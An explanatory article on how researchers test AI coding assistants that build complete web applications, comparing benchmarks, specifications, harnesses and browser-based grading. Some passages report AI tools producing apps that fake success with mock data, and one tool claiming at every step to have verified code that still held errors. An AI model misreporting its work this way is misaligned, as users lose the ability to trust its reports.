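# Testing whether AI coding assistants build complete full-stack web applications, in mainstream and niche technology stacks

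## What a full-stack application is and what it means for one to be complete

A full-stack web application is a program that people use through a web browser and that keeps its data on a server. It has a user interface, server code, an API (application programming interface) between the two, and a database. Examples include web shops, library catalogues and appointment calendars.

Building a full-stack application used to take a programmer days or weeks. AI coding assistants now attempt the whole job from a written description. The term covers any AI tool that writes the application, including assistants inside a code editor, such as Cursor, agents that work from the command line, such as Claude Code, and hosted app builders, such as Lovable. Each is a language model plus the software around it. Evaluators give the assistant a specification, which is a written description of what the application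 must do, then start the finished application and try to use it to see how much of what was specified works. Some also check whether the result changes when the assistant has to use little-known programming tools instead of popular ones.

### One booking, from the click to the database and back

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had assistants build the same 17 applications with six sets of tools. They published the complete prompt for one application, a meeting-room booking system, which makes it a convenient example.

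The prompt specifies three database tables. The `users` table holds names, email addresses and departments. The `meeting_rooms` table holds each room's location, capacity and amenities. The `bookings` table links a room and a user to a start time, an end time and a status. The prompt also lists nine short requirements. Users log in, manage a profile and belong to a department. They can create, view, change and delete both rooms and bookings (known as CRUD, for create, read, update, delete). They can also check when a room is free and filter the list of rooms. Each booking has a status, and the system must detect time conflicts.

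Suppose Ana wants to book Room 4 on Tuesday from 10:30 to 11:30. She fills in a form and clicks "Book". The form is part of the interface, or front end, which is the code that runs in her browser. That code puts the room, the times and a title into a message and sends it over the network to an address such as `/api/bookings`. The API is the set of these addresses, along with the format of the messages each one accepts and the replies it returns. Ana's browser also sends a token, a short signed text it received when she logged in.

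On the server, the back-end code checks the signature on the token to establish who sent the request, checks that the times make sense, and looks for a clash. Two bookings of one room overlap exactly when each starts before the other ends:

start₁ < end₂ and start₂ < end₁

Suppose a colleague has booked Room 4 from 10:00 to 11:00 and Ana requests it from 10:30 to 11:30. The colleague's booking starts before Ana's would end, and Ana's would start before the colleague's ends, so the server must refuse her request. If she requested 11:00 to 12:00 instead, her booking would start exactly when the colleague's ends, so the server would accept it. The prompt doesn't include this rule, only the words "Time conflict detection", so the assistant has to work out whether back-to-back meetings clash and whether a cancelled booking still blocks the room.

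To compare times, the server needs the existing bookings, which are in the database. It reads them through an object-relational mapper, or ORM, which translates between the objects in the server program and the rows in the tables. If the server finds no clash, it writes a new row to `bookings` through the ORM and sends back a success code, and the interface adds the meeting to Ana's calendar. If there is a clash, the server returns an error code and the interface has to show her something useful. A small mismatch anywhere on this route is enough to break it, such as a front end that sends a field named `start` to a server that reads `start_time`.

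### The same parts from different tools

A technology stack is the set of languages, frameworks and database tools used to build an application. A framework is ready-made code that sets the general structure of a program and leaves the details to the programmer. Gu and colleagues kept the booking system's requirements the same and changed only the stack. Two of their six stacks compare as follows.

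| Part | Its job in a booking | JavaScript stack | Rust stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Form and calendar | React | SolidJS |
| Server code and API | Token check, clash check, replies | Express.js | Actix Web |
| ORM | Objects to rows and back | Prisma | SeaORM |
| Database | Keeps the three tables | PostgreSQL | PostgreSQL |

Ana should not notice any difference between the two, but they differ considerably for the programmer, mostly on the server. An Express.js server can run plain JavaScript directly, so a misspelt field name may go unnoticed until the server runs that line to handle a booking. Rust code must first go through a compiler, which translates the whole program and stops with an error if the types of data do not fit together. With Prisma, the programmer describes the `bookings` table in a schema file, using Prisma's own notation. With SeaORM, the table becomes a data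 type in Rust. The interface code is more alike, since both React and SolidJS let programmers write HTML-like markup inside JavaScript, though they update the page by different mechanisms.

The JavaScript stack is the mainstream one, with many users and much public code, while the Rust stack is closer to the niche end. Gu and colleagues base this ordering on stars (bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub), the number of questions tagged with each tool on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and how often job advertisements mention the tools. They list more than 223,000 stars for React and 34,200 for SolidJS, and they rate demand in job advertisements as high for the JavaScript stack and low for the Rust stack.

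All the measures rank that pair the same way, but this isn't true of every pair. The Python framework FastAPI has 89,400 stars in the same comparison, more than the roughly 85,000 for its older rival Django, but Django has over 100,000 questions on Stack Overflow and FastAPI has over 20,000. Some of the star counts also look like mistakes. Gu and colleagues give 423 for Gin and 460 for Hibernate, though both are well-established server-side tools.

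Rankings of whole languages have the same problem. TechRepublic's *TIOBE Index for November 2026* (2026) reports that Python ranks first in the TIOBE index, which is based on skilled engineers, courses and vendors. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that TypeScript overtook Python in use on GitHub in August 2025. The analyst firm RedMonk has combined GitHub and Stack Overflow data since 2012, and in 2025 it called the Stack Overflow half "increasingly questionable". RedMonk (2026) connects the forum's decline with the rise of coding assistants, so the tools under test are making one measure of language popularity less reliable.

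These measures only approximate what matters here, which is how much code in a given stack a model was trained on. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count that code, so popularity has to serve as a proxy.

"Niche" is a matter of degree. Gu and colleagues introduce all six of their stacks as mainstream but then describe the Rust one as emerging. Rust ranked 13th in the TIOBE index in June 2025, and it was in the top ten until Go displaced it in November 2026. Gu and colleagues count 38,000 well-starred GitHub projects in Rust, compared with 185,000 in Python and 1,200 in Erlang, which is clearly niche. A poor result in the Rust stack therefore comes from the less popular end of a fairly popular range, and results could be worse in less popular stacks.

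### What "complete" means

The standard definition of functional completeness comes from ISO/IEC 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard for software quality. A product is functionally complete if it provides a set of functions that "covers all the specified tasks and intended users' objectives". This definition is from the current second edition, which replaced the 2011 edition in November 2023.

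In the January 2026 draft of a companion standard on measurement, number 25023, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), this becomes a fraction:

X = 1 − A/B

Here B is the number of functions in the specification and A is the number missing. A note to the formula says a function is missing when the product cannot perform it. If a "Book" button doesn't make a booking, the booking function counts as missing, however good the button looks.

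The score from this formula depends on how the evaluator counts functions. If each of the nine requirements in the booking prompt counts as one function, a build (one application from one run of the assistant) that lacks only conflict detection scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. But "CRUD operations for meeting rooms" describes four functions, and so does the matching line for bookings. If the evaluator splits both, there are 15 functions and the same build scores 0.93. Either way, conflict detection counts no more than filtering the room list, which few users would miss as badly. ISO/IEC also caution that such values depend on how thorough the testing was.

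Completeness is one of three components of what the standard calls functional suitability. Another is functional correctness, the capability to give accurate results. Suppose the booking system detects conflicts but rejects Ana's 11:00 meeting because the previous one ends at 11:00. The function is present, but its result is wrong. In principle the evaluator should count this under correctness, for which the draft has a separate formula of the same form, but evaluations of generated applications tend to merge the two. A tester who books an occupied room and sees a success message records a failure without needing to know whether the conflict check is faulty or missing. Functional completeness, as this field uses the term, is the degree to which everything in the specification is present and works for a user, which includes much of correctness.

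Security and maintainability are further from completeness, as they are two of the standard's nine top-level characteristics, alongside functional suitability as a whole. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), an identical national edition of the standard, defines security in terms of access that matches each person's authorization and defence against attack. Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently maintainers can change a product. A booking system may be fully complete even if any logged-in user can cancel anyone's meeting, since the prompt has no rule against it, or if its entire server is in a single file that is hard to edit.

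### Four states of the booking system

The worst case is an application that does not start. This can happen because a package fails to install, the compiler stops with an error, or the server has the wrong address for the database. Every function then counts as missing under the formula, so X is 0, even if a programmer could fix the problem by changing one line.

A second build starts and lets people log in, add rooms and make bookings, but it doesn't detect conflicting bookings. Ana gets her confirmation for 10:30 and arrives to find another meeting in the room. This build scored 0.89 or 0.93 above, but it is about as useful to the office as a shared spreadsheet.

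A third build looks finished but saves nothing. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren et al., 2026) describes a generated website whose form accepts an entry and displays a success notice, although there is no server or database to store it. Such pages often run on mock data, which are invented values written into the code to make the page look as if it had a working server and database. Ana sees her booking appear, but her colleagues never see it, and it disappears when she reloads the page. A tester who clicks through the application once may well pass it. To catch the fault, the tester has to reload the page, log in as a second user, or check the `bookings` table.

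The fourth build does everything in the prompt. A booking is still there after a restart, other users can see it, and the server rejects any booking that conflicts with it. Real builds can also fall between these states. For example, the rooms may come from the database while the bookings exist only in the browser.

### Why older tests left the question open

Until recently, most tests of AI coding covered smaller tasks. In HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark, a model writes a single function from a short description, and unit tests (scripts that run the function) compare its output with the right answer. In SWE-Bench, a model fixes a reported bug in an existing project. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vibe Code Bench* that HumanEval doesn't involve multi-file applications or deployment, and that SWE-Bench assumes a codebase that someone else has already built.

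In the booking system, for example, a model can write a correct overlap function that passes every unit test and then produce a server that never calls it. A model that repairs a fault in a working booking system starts with the tables, the login and the API, so the repair doesn't test whether it can build those parts, which is where the third build went wrong.

Tran and colleagues, whose own benchmark has models build whole web applications, also report that MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 2.8 points apart on SWE-Bench but 42.7 points apart on building whole applications. This is only one pair, chosen by researchers with an interest in promoting their new benchmark, and part of the contrast may only mean that strong models now score close together near the top of the older test. Still, a buyer comparing these two models by their bug-fixing scores would have had little indication of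 how much they differ at building whole applications.

### Three benchmarks with nearly the same name

*FullStack Bench*, the oldest of the three, uses "full-stack" to mean a wide range of programming work, and it does not test whole applications. ByteDance's Seed Foundation Code Team (2024) had a language model sort 500,000 Stack Overflow questions by subject, kept the 11 most common domains, including mathematics, machine learning and data analysis, and assembled 3,374 problems in 16 programming languages. Each problem has an average of about 4.5 unit tests. The score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with its first answer. The reference solutions average 153 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or perhaps fifteen lines of code.

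The benchmark separated models rather poorly in desktop and web development, one of its 11 domains. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model of the time, scored 51.5% on those problems, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model, scored 41.3%. Across all domains, they scored 65.6% and 30.7%. These scores give little indication of whether a model could have built Ana's booking system.

The other two benchmarks do concern web applications. Fullstack-Bench, with a hyphen and a small "s", comes from the back-end company Convex. *Introducing Fullstack-Bench* (Jayakar, 2025) describes three applications whose front end is already written, so the assistant writes only the back end. FullStack-Bench, with a hyphen and a capital "S", comes from Lu and colleagues (February 2026) and tests the interface, API and database of complete generated websites. A "FullStack Bench" score cited without a date or author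 could come from any of the three, so readers should check which one is meant.

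## What the assistant is given: the specification, the tools and the help

The wording of the request given to a coding assistant limits what the tests can check. Vals AI ran into this problem while building its Vibe Code Bench benchmark. In *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, Krishnan (2025) describes it as a paradox in which "the structures that enabled determinism reduced realism". A request that fixes every address and file name lets a script check the application and give the same result each time, but hardly any users write such requests. When users describe what they want in their own words, the assistant chooses the names, so whoever writes the script doesn't know where anything is.

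An office manager might ask for the booking system like this:

> People keep double-booking our meeting rooms. I'd like a website where staff can log in, see which rooms are free and book one. Nobody should be able to book a room that is already taken.

A developer with an automatic test in mind would write something closer to this:

```
POST /api/bookings
  send:   room_id, start_time, end_time, title
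  reply:  201 and the new booking, if the room is free
          409, if the times overlap another booking of that room
```

A short script can test the developer's version. It books Room 4 from 10:00 to 11:00 and checks for the code 201 ("created"), then requests the same room from 10:30 to 11:30 and checks for 409 ("conflict"). Given the manager's version, one assistant may put a "Book" button on each room's page, while another may have Ana drag the mouse across a calendar. The booking request could go to `/api/bookings`, `/reservations` or any other address, so a tester has to find the booking feature before testing it.

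Gu and colleagues' prompt for the booking system lies between the two. It lists the columns of all three tables and includes the address and password of the PostgreSQL database. For the API, it specifies only "RESTful endpoints", which follow a general style where each address stands for a kind of thing, such as rooms or bookings. A tester could therefore look for a new row in the `bookings` table, but would have to read the generated code to find out where to send a request.

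*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has assistants write an API server with no user interface and then change it up to 100 times. The instructions contain everything a model needs to pass the tests at the first attempt, down to which fields may be empty. A program generates the specification as structured data, so it can also generate the tests without a language model. The tests only send requests and read replies, so they work on a server in any programming language. But someone who can write instructions this exact has already done much of the design, and without a user interface, the tests can't show whether a person could use the result.

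Krishnan's team at Vals AI tried having language models turn plain-language descriptions into unit tests and into scripts that control a browser. They dropped both in favour of a browser agent, an AI model that operates a web browser and follows written steps as a user would.

### One hundred specifications

Vibe Code Bench has 100 specifications. Fifty form the test set used for the published ranking, and Vals AI withholds these so that developers can't tune their models to them. The other fifty form a validation set, which Tran and colleagues call private in their text but public in one table.

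The ideas came from popular consumer apps, start-up proposals, consulting firms' case studies and tools that companies commonly need internally. Tran and colleagues sort the 100 applications into 24 for personal use, 45 that a solo founder might build to start a business, and 31 internal company tools. The meeting-room system would belong with the company tools. Of the 100, 28 need an outside service: nine only send email, six only take payments and 13 do both.

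GPT-5 wrote the first draft of each specification, along with 6 to 23 workflows. A workflow is one user task tested from start to finish, such as creating an account and publishing a post. Two product managers then edited the specification and accepted, changed or rejected each workflow. Before finalizing both, they compared every workflow with the specification line by line. A language model searched for remaining mismatches and for steps that nobody could carry out in a browser, and people corrected what it found.

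According to the benchmark's website, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, each specification is less than a page long. The website also mentions 20 to 60 tests per specification, which seems inconsistent with the paper's total of 964 workflows, or fewer than ten per specification.

The specifications are supposed to read like requests from people without technical training. Tran and colleagues print one in full, for a small social network called Zeeter. It contains almost no technical terms, but it has headings such as "User Roles" and "Primary User Flows" and separates what guests may do from what members may do. This is closer to what a careful product manager would write after talking to the client than to what most people would write unprompted. A model that does well on it might do worse on a three-sentence request from an office manager.

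To keep the tests fair, Vals AI requires the specification to include every feature that a test checks, unless a qualified engineer would consider the feature clearly implied. Any specific name or email address used in a test must also be in the specification or be something the tester can type in. For example, a test of the booking system couldn't begin with "open Room 4" unless the specification listed Room 4 or the tester created it first.

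How well this works depends on whether engineers would agree about what the specification requires. If it only rules out double bookings, most would accept a test that books back-to-back meetings. They might disagree about cancelled meetings, so a fair evaluator would add a sentence about those to the specification or leave them out of the tests.

The Zeeter tests have similar cases. The specification limits posts to 280 characters, so the tester submits 281 letters, which the application must refuse, and then 280, which it must accept. The specification also includes a "Trending" order but doesn't define it, so the tester creates two posts, likes only the older one and checks that it comes first, as it would under almost any sensible definition. Another test requires a success message after a member updates a profile. The specification doesn't mention one, but the general instructions to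 the model call for feedback to the user after every operation.

Vals AI has revised the material twice. In February 2026 it clarified how users should log in and added detail to the specifications for some of the tested features. In November 2026 it left the specifications unchanged but fixed or removed test steps that were impossible or ambiguous. Some steps had therefore broken the rule for up to a year, despite the reviews.

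### The build environment

The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and sets its limits. Vals AI uses a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness for programming. Each model gets its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs, where it can use a terminal, edit files, search the web, and open a browser to read documentation or try out its app. Tran and colleagues count 22 tools, but the models made about 95% of their calls to five of them: the terminal, the file editor, the browser and two database tools.

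The application can use three services. Supabase provides a PostgreSQL database, user login and file storage. Stripe, a payment service, runs in test mode, so the application can charge a card without moving real money. MailHog accepts the application's emails and displays them on a web page instead of delivering them. Vals AI supplies the services' addresses and keys in a settings file, and the model has to connect the application to each service. The booking system would need Supabase for the accounts and the three tables, and perhaps MailHog for the email confirming Ana's booking.

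Every model has five hours per application. Vals AI originally also set a limit of 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the model's work. Krishnan had favoured counting turns because the count doesn't depend on how fast a provider runs the model and doesn't penalize models for reasoning at length. Vals AI kept only the time limit because it hoped to test other harnesses and finished products later, and many of those don't show how many turns a model takes. A time limit can also apply to a human developer. The website still lists both limits.

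In early trials, some models were still adding features when the time ran out. They scored zero because they hadn't prepared the application for submission. Vals AI now warns models 30 minutes before the end. Most models finish long before the time limit. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the ranking on 3 December 2026, took about 41 minutes per application on average. The limit matters more for slow models such as GLM-5, which averaged 224 minutes in runs reported by Tran and colleagues.

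To submit its application, the model must leave a file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts several containers together. One command must then build and start the whole application, and the interface must be reachable at one address that Vals AI has set in advance. The browser agent uses this address to open the front page, and from there it can look for the "Book" button itself. The application consists of containers and the model already works inside one, so Vals AI runs containers within containers. The evaluators can later start the same package on a clean machine, without relying on anything the model happened to install.

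### Why every model builds in the same stack

The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each specification, requires React with Vite (a tool that prepares the interface code for the browser) and Supabase as the back end, and recommends Tailwind CSS for styling. The model may add a small Express.js server only where Supabase can't do the job, for instance to keep a payment key secret. None of the specifications names a technology stack, which Vals AI's website presents as giving models the freedom to choose, despite the system prompt's requirements.

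Tran and colleagues explain that without this rule the applications differed too much to evaluate consistently in large numbers. Krishnan adds that models sometimes chose a stack and then failed to set it up properly. Vals AI wanted a low score to reflect the difficulty of the application rather than a vague prompt, so the team ran several models on a few specifications and revised the instructions based on where the models failed. The team stopped revising when all the leading models could build a small test application that used every service.

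The team adapted the model's instructions from open-source system prompts, using suggestions from Lovable and OpenAI. The instructions are several times longer than the specification that follows them. They include detailed advice on settings files and network addresses, require the model to test the application before submitting it, and ban mock payments and fake emails. An office manager would not write such instructions, but commercial app builders add their own to whatever the customer types. Combining a short request with long expert instructions is therefore a fair imitation of how people use these products.

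When a test fixes the stack, its scores can't show whether a model would choose suitable tools, although the assistant often makes that choice in ordinary use. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) lists such architectural decisions among the possible sources of security flaws.

The scores also don't show how the same model would do in Django or Rust, and Tran and colleagues list the single stack among the benchmark's limitations. Supabase also replaces much of the server code that would otherwise be written by hand. In the booking system, it would provide the login, the database and a ready-made API, so the model would mainly have to define the tables, set the access rules and decide where to put the overlap check. In the Express.js and Rust stacks that Gu and colleagues tested, the assistant has to write the overlap check and the code that responds to requests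 itself. A high score on Vibe Code Bench is therefore weaker evidence about server code than about interfaces.

### How much a person may help

Vibe Code Bench allows no help once the build has started. Under the system prompt, the model "CANNOT interact with the user at any point", and nobody edits the code afterwards. The benchmark therefore measures what an assistant delivers on its own, including whether it notices its own mistakes. Krishnan credits the unexpectedly good early results of the Qwen and GLM models largely to their testing their work before submitting it. The method is also harsh on applications that don't start, since a user could often get them running by pasting the error message into the chat.

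Some evaluators let the assistant repair its code after an error. Gu and colleagues, for example, passed raw error messages back to the assistant until the application worked or the attempts ran out. The result then depends on the assistant's skill at repairing code as well as writing it.

Sobal and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps. In their test, the model has to make five changes in each turn after the first build, and a run ends when the server fails its tests and the model has no retries left. With no retries, GLM-5 in the harness OpenCode passed 4.5 turns on average. With two retries per turn and a detailed account of each failed check, it passed 57.0. It passed 10.7 when it was told only that some test had failed. Tests described as "with feedback" can therefore be very different, so an evaluator has to report what the messages contained. Most of the gain for the stronger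 models came within the first five attempts.

Such detailed messages require a test suite, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Error messages from the application are easier to get, but they reveal only some faults. A server crash produces an error, but a booking system with no conflict check accepts Ana's 10:30 meeting without one, so the user has nothing to pass on until somebody tries to double-book a room.

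In free conversation, a person tries the application, describes what is wrong and asks for changes. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who used this method to build an application for managing school trips. She wrote the specification, tested the result and had Google's tool correct the bugs, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the application she needed. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a related case in which the tool claimed at every step to have verified its code, but left errors for the user to find.

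This is probably the closest of the three to how people work with coding assistants, and the hardest to use for comparing assistants, because the outcome also depends on the person. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web applications by prompting alone, without seeing any code. The students' scores correlated with their achievement in computer science (r = 0.39) and with their writing skill (r = 0.29). Squaring these correlations shows that achievement alone could account for about 15% of the variation in scores, and writing skill alone for about 8%. All the students used the same platform, so the choice of assistant does not explain the differences between them. An evaluator who compared two assistants with one user each could easily mistake a difference between the users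 for one between the assistants.

*VibeSWEBench* is a benchmark that includes user corrections. Its 109 tasks include building new software, extending it and repairing it over several rounds. A fixed set of tasks makes the comparison fairer, though a real user's corrections would depend on what that user noticed.

### Testing a model and testing a product

Every model in Vals AI's ranking ran in OpenHands with the same tools and instructions, so differences in score should come from the models themselves or from how well each one suits OpenHands. Sobal and colleagues found that the choice of harness can have a large effect. They ran seven open models in several harnesses, and the stronger models passed up to six times as many turns in their best harness as in their worst. The order of the models also changed. GLM-5 came first in OpenCode with 57.0 turns but passed only 15.1 in Mini-SWE, a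 simpler harness, where Qwen3.5-122B had the highest average at 33.1 (a lead that could be due to chance).

OpenHands, the harness on which Vibe Code Bench is based, gave the worst results for six of the seven models. One reason was a safeguard against endless loops, which raised an error when a model sent the same message four times in a row. The session never recovered, and this ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs. Vals AI has modified its copy of OpenHands and sets a different kind of task, so the same fault may not affect its ranking. Still, a common harness may suit some models better than others, and Tran and colleagues accept that some might score higher in a different one.

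People who pay for a coding assistant usually get a model and a harness together, often with templates and hosting as well. Testing the whole product shows what they would get, but it can't show why one product does better than another. For example, AfterQuery, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, tested two Google products in December 2025. Google AI Studio scored 50.3%, and the command-line tool Gemini CLI scored 0.0%. AI Studio ran Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini CLI ran the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap could come from the model, the harness or both.

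### App-Bench: ten products and six tasks

Those two scores come from AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, in which each product had to build six applications, including a financial dashboard, a pharmacy system and a hospital management system. The prompt gave a short description and a numbered list of 20 to 40 required features, and told the assistant to make all technical decisions itself without asking follow-up questions. Each feature was worth one point, so the assistants could see what the graders would look for. Two developers graded every application by hand and settled their disagreements together.

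| Product | Features working | Model, where named |
|---|---|---|
| Orchids | 76.8% | |
| Claude Code | 67.5% | Opus 4.5 |
| v0 | 64.9% | |
| Bolt | 53.6% | |
| Google AI Studio | 50.3% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Codex | 38.4% | GPT-5.1 Codex Max |
| Replit | 35.1% | |
| Cursor | 27.8% | Composer 1 |
| Lovable | 25.8% | |
| Gemini CLI | 0.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

AfterQuery advertises "zero human edits", and nobody edited the code, but people did supply keys for outside services on request, enter the settings and put the finished applications online. In Vibe Code Bench, the model has to prepare its own deployment and loses every point if it makes a mistake there.

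Each product also had three attempts at each task, and only the best one counted. In AfterQuery's example, a product that scores 25, 0 and 30 out of 40 receives 30, or 75%, although its average is 46%. The published scores are thus closer to what a user could get by making three attempts and keeping the best than to what a first attempt would produce.

The tools also had different starting points. AfterQuery gave a project template for the Next.js framework to the command-line and editor tools, a group in which it includes Google AI Studio, but not to the five hosted app builders. A template saves work, but it also commits the assistant to a framework, and several of the tools given one failed because they used outdated Next.js or Supabase functions. AfterQuery found that the app builders did "slightly" better on average. Based on the table, they averaged 51.2%, compared with 36.8% for the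 other group. Gemini CLI's score of zero accounts for most of that gap, since the other group would average 46.0% without it.

Six tasks are very few for ranking ten products. The average score was 65.4% on the financial dashboard and 27.6% on the hospital system, so replacing one or two tasks could change every product's score a lot. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of features out of 151, or about 25 per task. Orchids leads Claude Code by 14 features, fewer than a product would lose by completely failing one average task.

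Vibe Code Bench gives a rough idea of how uncertain App-Bench's scores are. Tran and colleagues report a standard error of 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex over 50 applications, which implies that its scores on individual applications had a standard deviation of about 33 points. With the same spread, six applications would give a standard error of 33/√6, or between 13 and 14 points. Taking the best of three attempts probably reduces the spread, and comparisons are somewhat firmer because every product had the same six tasks. App-Bench is good evidence that Orchids did better than Lovable in December 2025, but Claude Code's four-feature lead over v0 is too small to tell them apart reliably.

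## Testing the running application through its interface

The two developers who graded App-Bench worked through every application by hand, which would take a long time on a larger benchmark. In *WebGen-Bench*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that one person, taking at least a minute per check, would need 10.8 hours to carry out the benchmark's 647 checks once, at a cost of about $378. They tested 16 combinations of model and harness, which at that rate would have taken about 170 hours and cost $6,000. Most evaluators therefore automate the testing. They differ mainly in how much of the test they specify in advance rather than leave to the tester.

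Preventing double booking is a good feature for comparing their methods, because a tester can't tell whether it works by looking at a page. The tester has to book Room 4, request it again for an overlapping time, and see whether the application refuses.

### Scripts with fixed commands

A browser script is a program that operates a web browser through a fixed series of commands. Developers often write such scripts with Playwright, a free tool from Microsoft. Once Room 4 has its first booking, the rest of the test might look like this:

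```
await page.getByLabel('Room').selectOption('Room 4');
await page.getByLabel('Start').fill('2026-12-08T10:30');
await page.getByLabel('End').fill('2026-12-08T11:30');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Book' }).click();
await expect(page.getByText('already booked')).toBeVisible();
```

The first three commands fill in the form, the fourth clicks the button, and the last checks for an error message. The evaluator needs only the script and a running application, and gets a pass or a failure. A run takes seconds, costs almost nothing and normally gives the same result every time.

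However, every command relies on wording that the assistant chose when it built the page. If the button's label is "Reserve", Playwright searches for "Book" until it times out and reports a failure. If the application refuses the booking with the message "Room 4 is taken at that time", the last command also fails, even though the feature works. The evaluator can prevent this by giving the exact wording in the specification, but that makes the task somewhat less realistic.

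Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) accept that drawback in *Web-Bench*, a benchmark of 50 projects, each divided into 20 tasks that build on one another, with an average of 3.6 Playwright tests per task. Engineers with five to ten years of experience designed the projects, and a senior engineer would need four to eight hours to complete one. Nine of the 50, all web shops, focus on server frameworks or databases. In one example, the second task relies on a page element called `main` that the assistant created in the first. The assistant has to know which elements the tests will look for, so the task descriptions have to match the tests closely. Xu's team checks each project for descriptions that are ambiguous or contradict the tests, and for tests that are too strict or too lax.

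For each task, the evaluation software sends the model the description and the current files, saves the files it returns, builds the project and runs the tests. If something fails, the model receives the error message and gets a second attempt, and a second failure ends the whole project. The message may show which name the script was looking for, so the model can use the retry to fix a build that failed only because it used a different label.

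This rule gives "pass@1" an unusual meaning. Xu and colleagues count only the tasks solved before the first failure, so later tasks that a model solves at the first attempt don't add to it. In their example, a model fails at task 6, recovers on the retry, and continues until it fails task 16 twice. Its pass@1 is 5/20, or 25%, and its pass@2, which includes retries, is 15/20, or 75%. Because the score measures how far a model gets, it doesn't show how many of the 20 features the model could have built. For example, if conflict detection were task 12 of a booking project, a model that failed twice at the login in task 3 would never attempt it.

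In April 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@1 of 25.1%, or about five tasks per project, using the best of five runs. Models have improved greatly since then, and the comparison was uneven even at the time. Input was cut off at 50,000 tokens for Anthropic's models and at 10,000 for the others. The reference solutions average about 1,950 lines of code, which is probably more than 10,000 tokens, so most models may have worked on the later tasks without all of their own code in the input.

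### Browser agents with a written list

A browser agent can follow an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Try to book Room 4 from 10:30 to 11:30 and check that the application refuses". It looks at the page, chooses an action such as a click, looks at the result and continues. If a button is labelled "Reserve" instead of "Book", the agent can still work out what it is for.

WebGen-Bench, by Lu and colleagues, was an early benchmark that tested generated websites through their interfaces. It contains 101 requests for websites, written without technical details. Each check gives an agent an operation to perform on the site and the result to expect. On a site for sharing skills, for example, the agent searches for users by skill, and the results should show people who have that skill. GPT-4o drafted the checks, and two doctoral students in computer science revised them.

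An agent called WebVoyager carries out the checks using Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that Lu's team chose partly because it is cheap to use. For each check, the agent returns YES, NO or PARTIAL, and PARTIAL earns half a point. A booking system that rejected Ana's request without explanation might receive PARTIAL. The agent can interact with the site only a limited number of times, and if it reaches the limit without an answer, a final prompt requires one. It can therefore return NO because it got stuck in the calendar and never attempted the second booking.

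The best general-purpose model in the original test, DeepSeek-R1 in the open-source app builder Bolt.diy, scored 27.8%. It scored 44.3% on checks of design, such as colour schemes, but only 21.1% on checks of functions. Newer systems soon beat these 2025 results. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) reports that a new agent system raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 26.4% to 51.9%. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports 85.6% for another system, but that system also received a picture of the homepage design, which makes the task easier.

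Vibe Code Bench has longer tests. Tran and colleagues first check whether the application starts and becomes reachable within three minutes. An application that fails this check fails every workflow.

For each workflow, the evaluation software then opens a new browser session and hands it to Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the published tests. The agent works from both the page and screenshots. A workflow has 10.5 substeps on average. In the style of the published examples, a workflow for double bookings might look like this:

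1. Sign up as `ana_12` with the password "UserPass123!".
2. Add a room called "Room 12-A".
3. Book it for Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00.
4. Verify that the booking appears in the calendar.
5. Sign out and sign up as `ben_12`.
6. Try to book the same room from 10:30 to 11:30.
7. Verify that the application refuses and shows a message.
8. Verify that the calendar still shows only one booking.

The agent marks each substep as passed or failed, and the workflow passes if nearly all of its substeps pass. The agent may take up to 100 steps per workflow. A step is one round of looking and acting, and a substep may take several. If the agent runs out of time or stops without returning its verdicts in the required form, the whole workflow fails.

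The "12" in the names is the workflow number. Tran and colleagues use different accounts and data in every workflow so that one test can't affect another. Otherwise, a booking left over from an earlier workflow could block the room, and the application would correctly refuse the booking in substep 3. The drawback is that the workflows repeat the same setup steps. All ten workflows published for the social network Zeeter include signing up for an account, so a build with a broken sign-up form would complete very few steps in any of them, even if everything else worked.

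A browser agent can also cope with mistakes in the test. In the Zeeter workflow for sorting posts, one substep is to sign out of `zeeter_7_a`, but the tester is logged in as `zeeter_7_b` at that point. An agent can guess the intended account, whereas a script would probably stop. However, an agent may interpret the same instructions differently from one run to the next, so its results are less repeatable than a script's.

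The double-booking workflow above can also miss a failure, because Ana and Ben use the same browser, one after the other. If the build stores its bookings only in that browser and checks for conflicts there, it can pass all eight substeps even though a colleague at another computer could still double-book Ana's room. To catch this, the evaluator has to use a second browser or check the database.

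### Exploring first and judging afterwards

In *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent first explores the application without seeing any criteria, because a tester with a list checks only what is on it. Other model runs then judge the record of what happened.

Liu's team at Tencent took 369 requests from an internal copy of Code Arena, a site where people compare applications built by different models. These requests resemble real ones more closely than those in most benchmarks do. Half are no longer than 105 characters, and 63% leave something important unclear. Three models each wrote a checklist for every request, one of the models merged the lists by majority vote, and people reviewed the result. This produced 5,088 criteria, about 14 per request. Seventeen models then each built an application for every request, for a total of 6,273 applications. The GPT models worked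 in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

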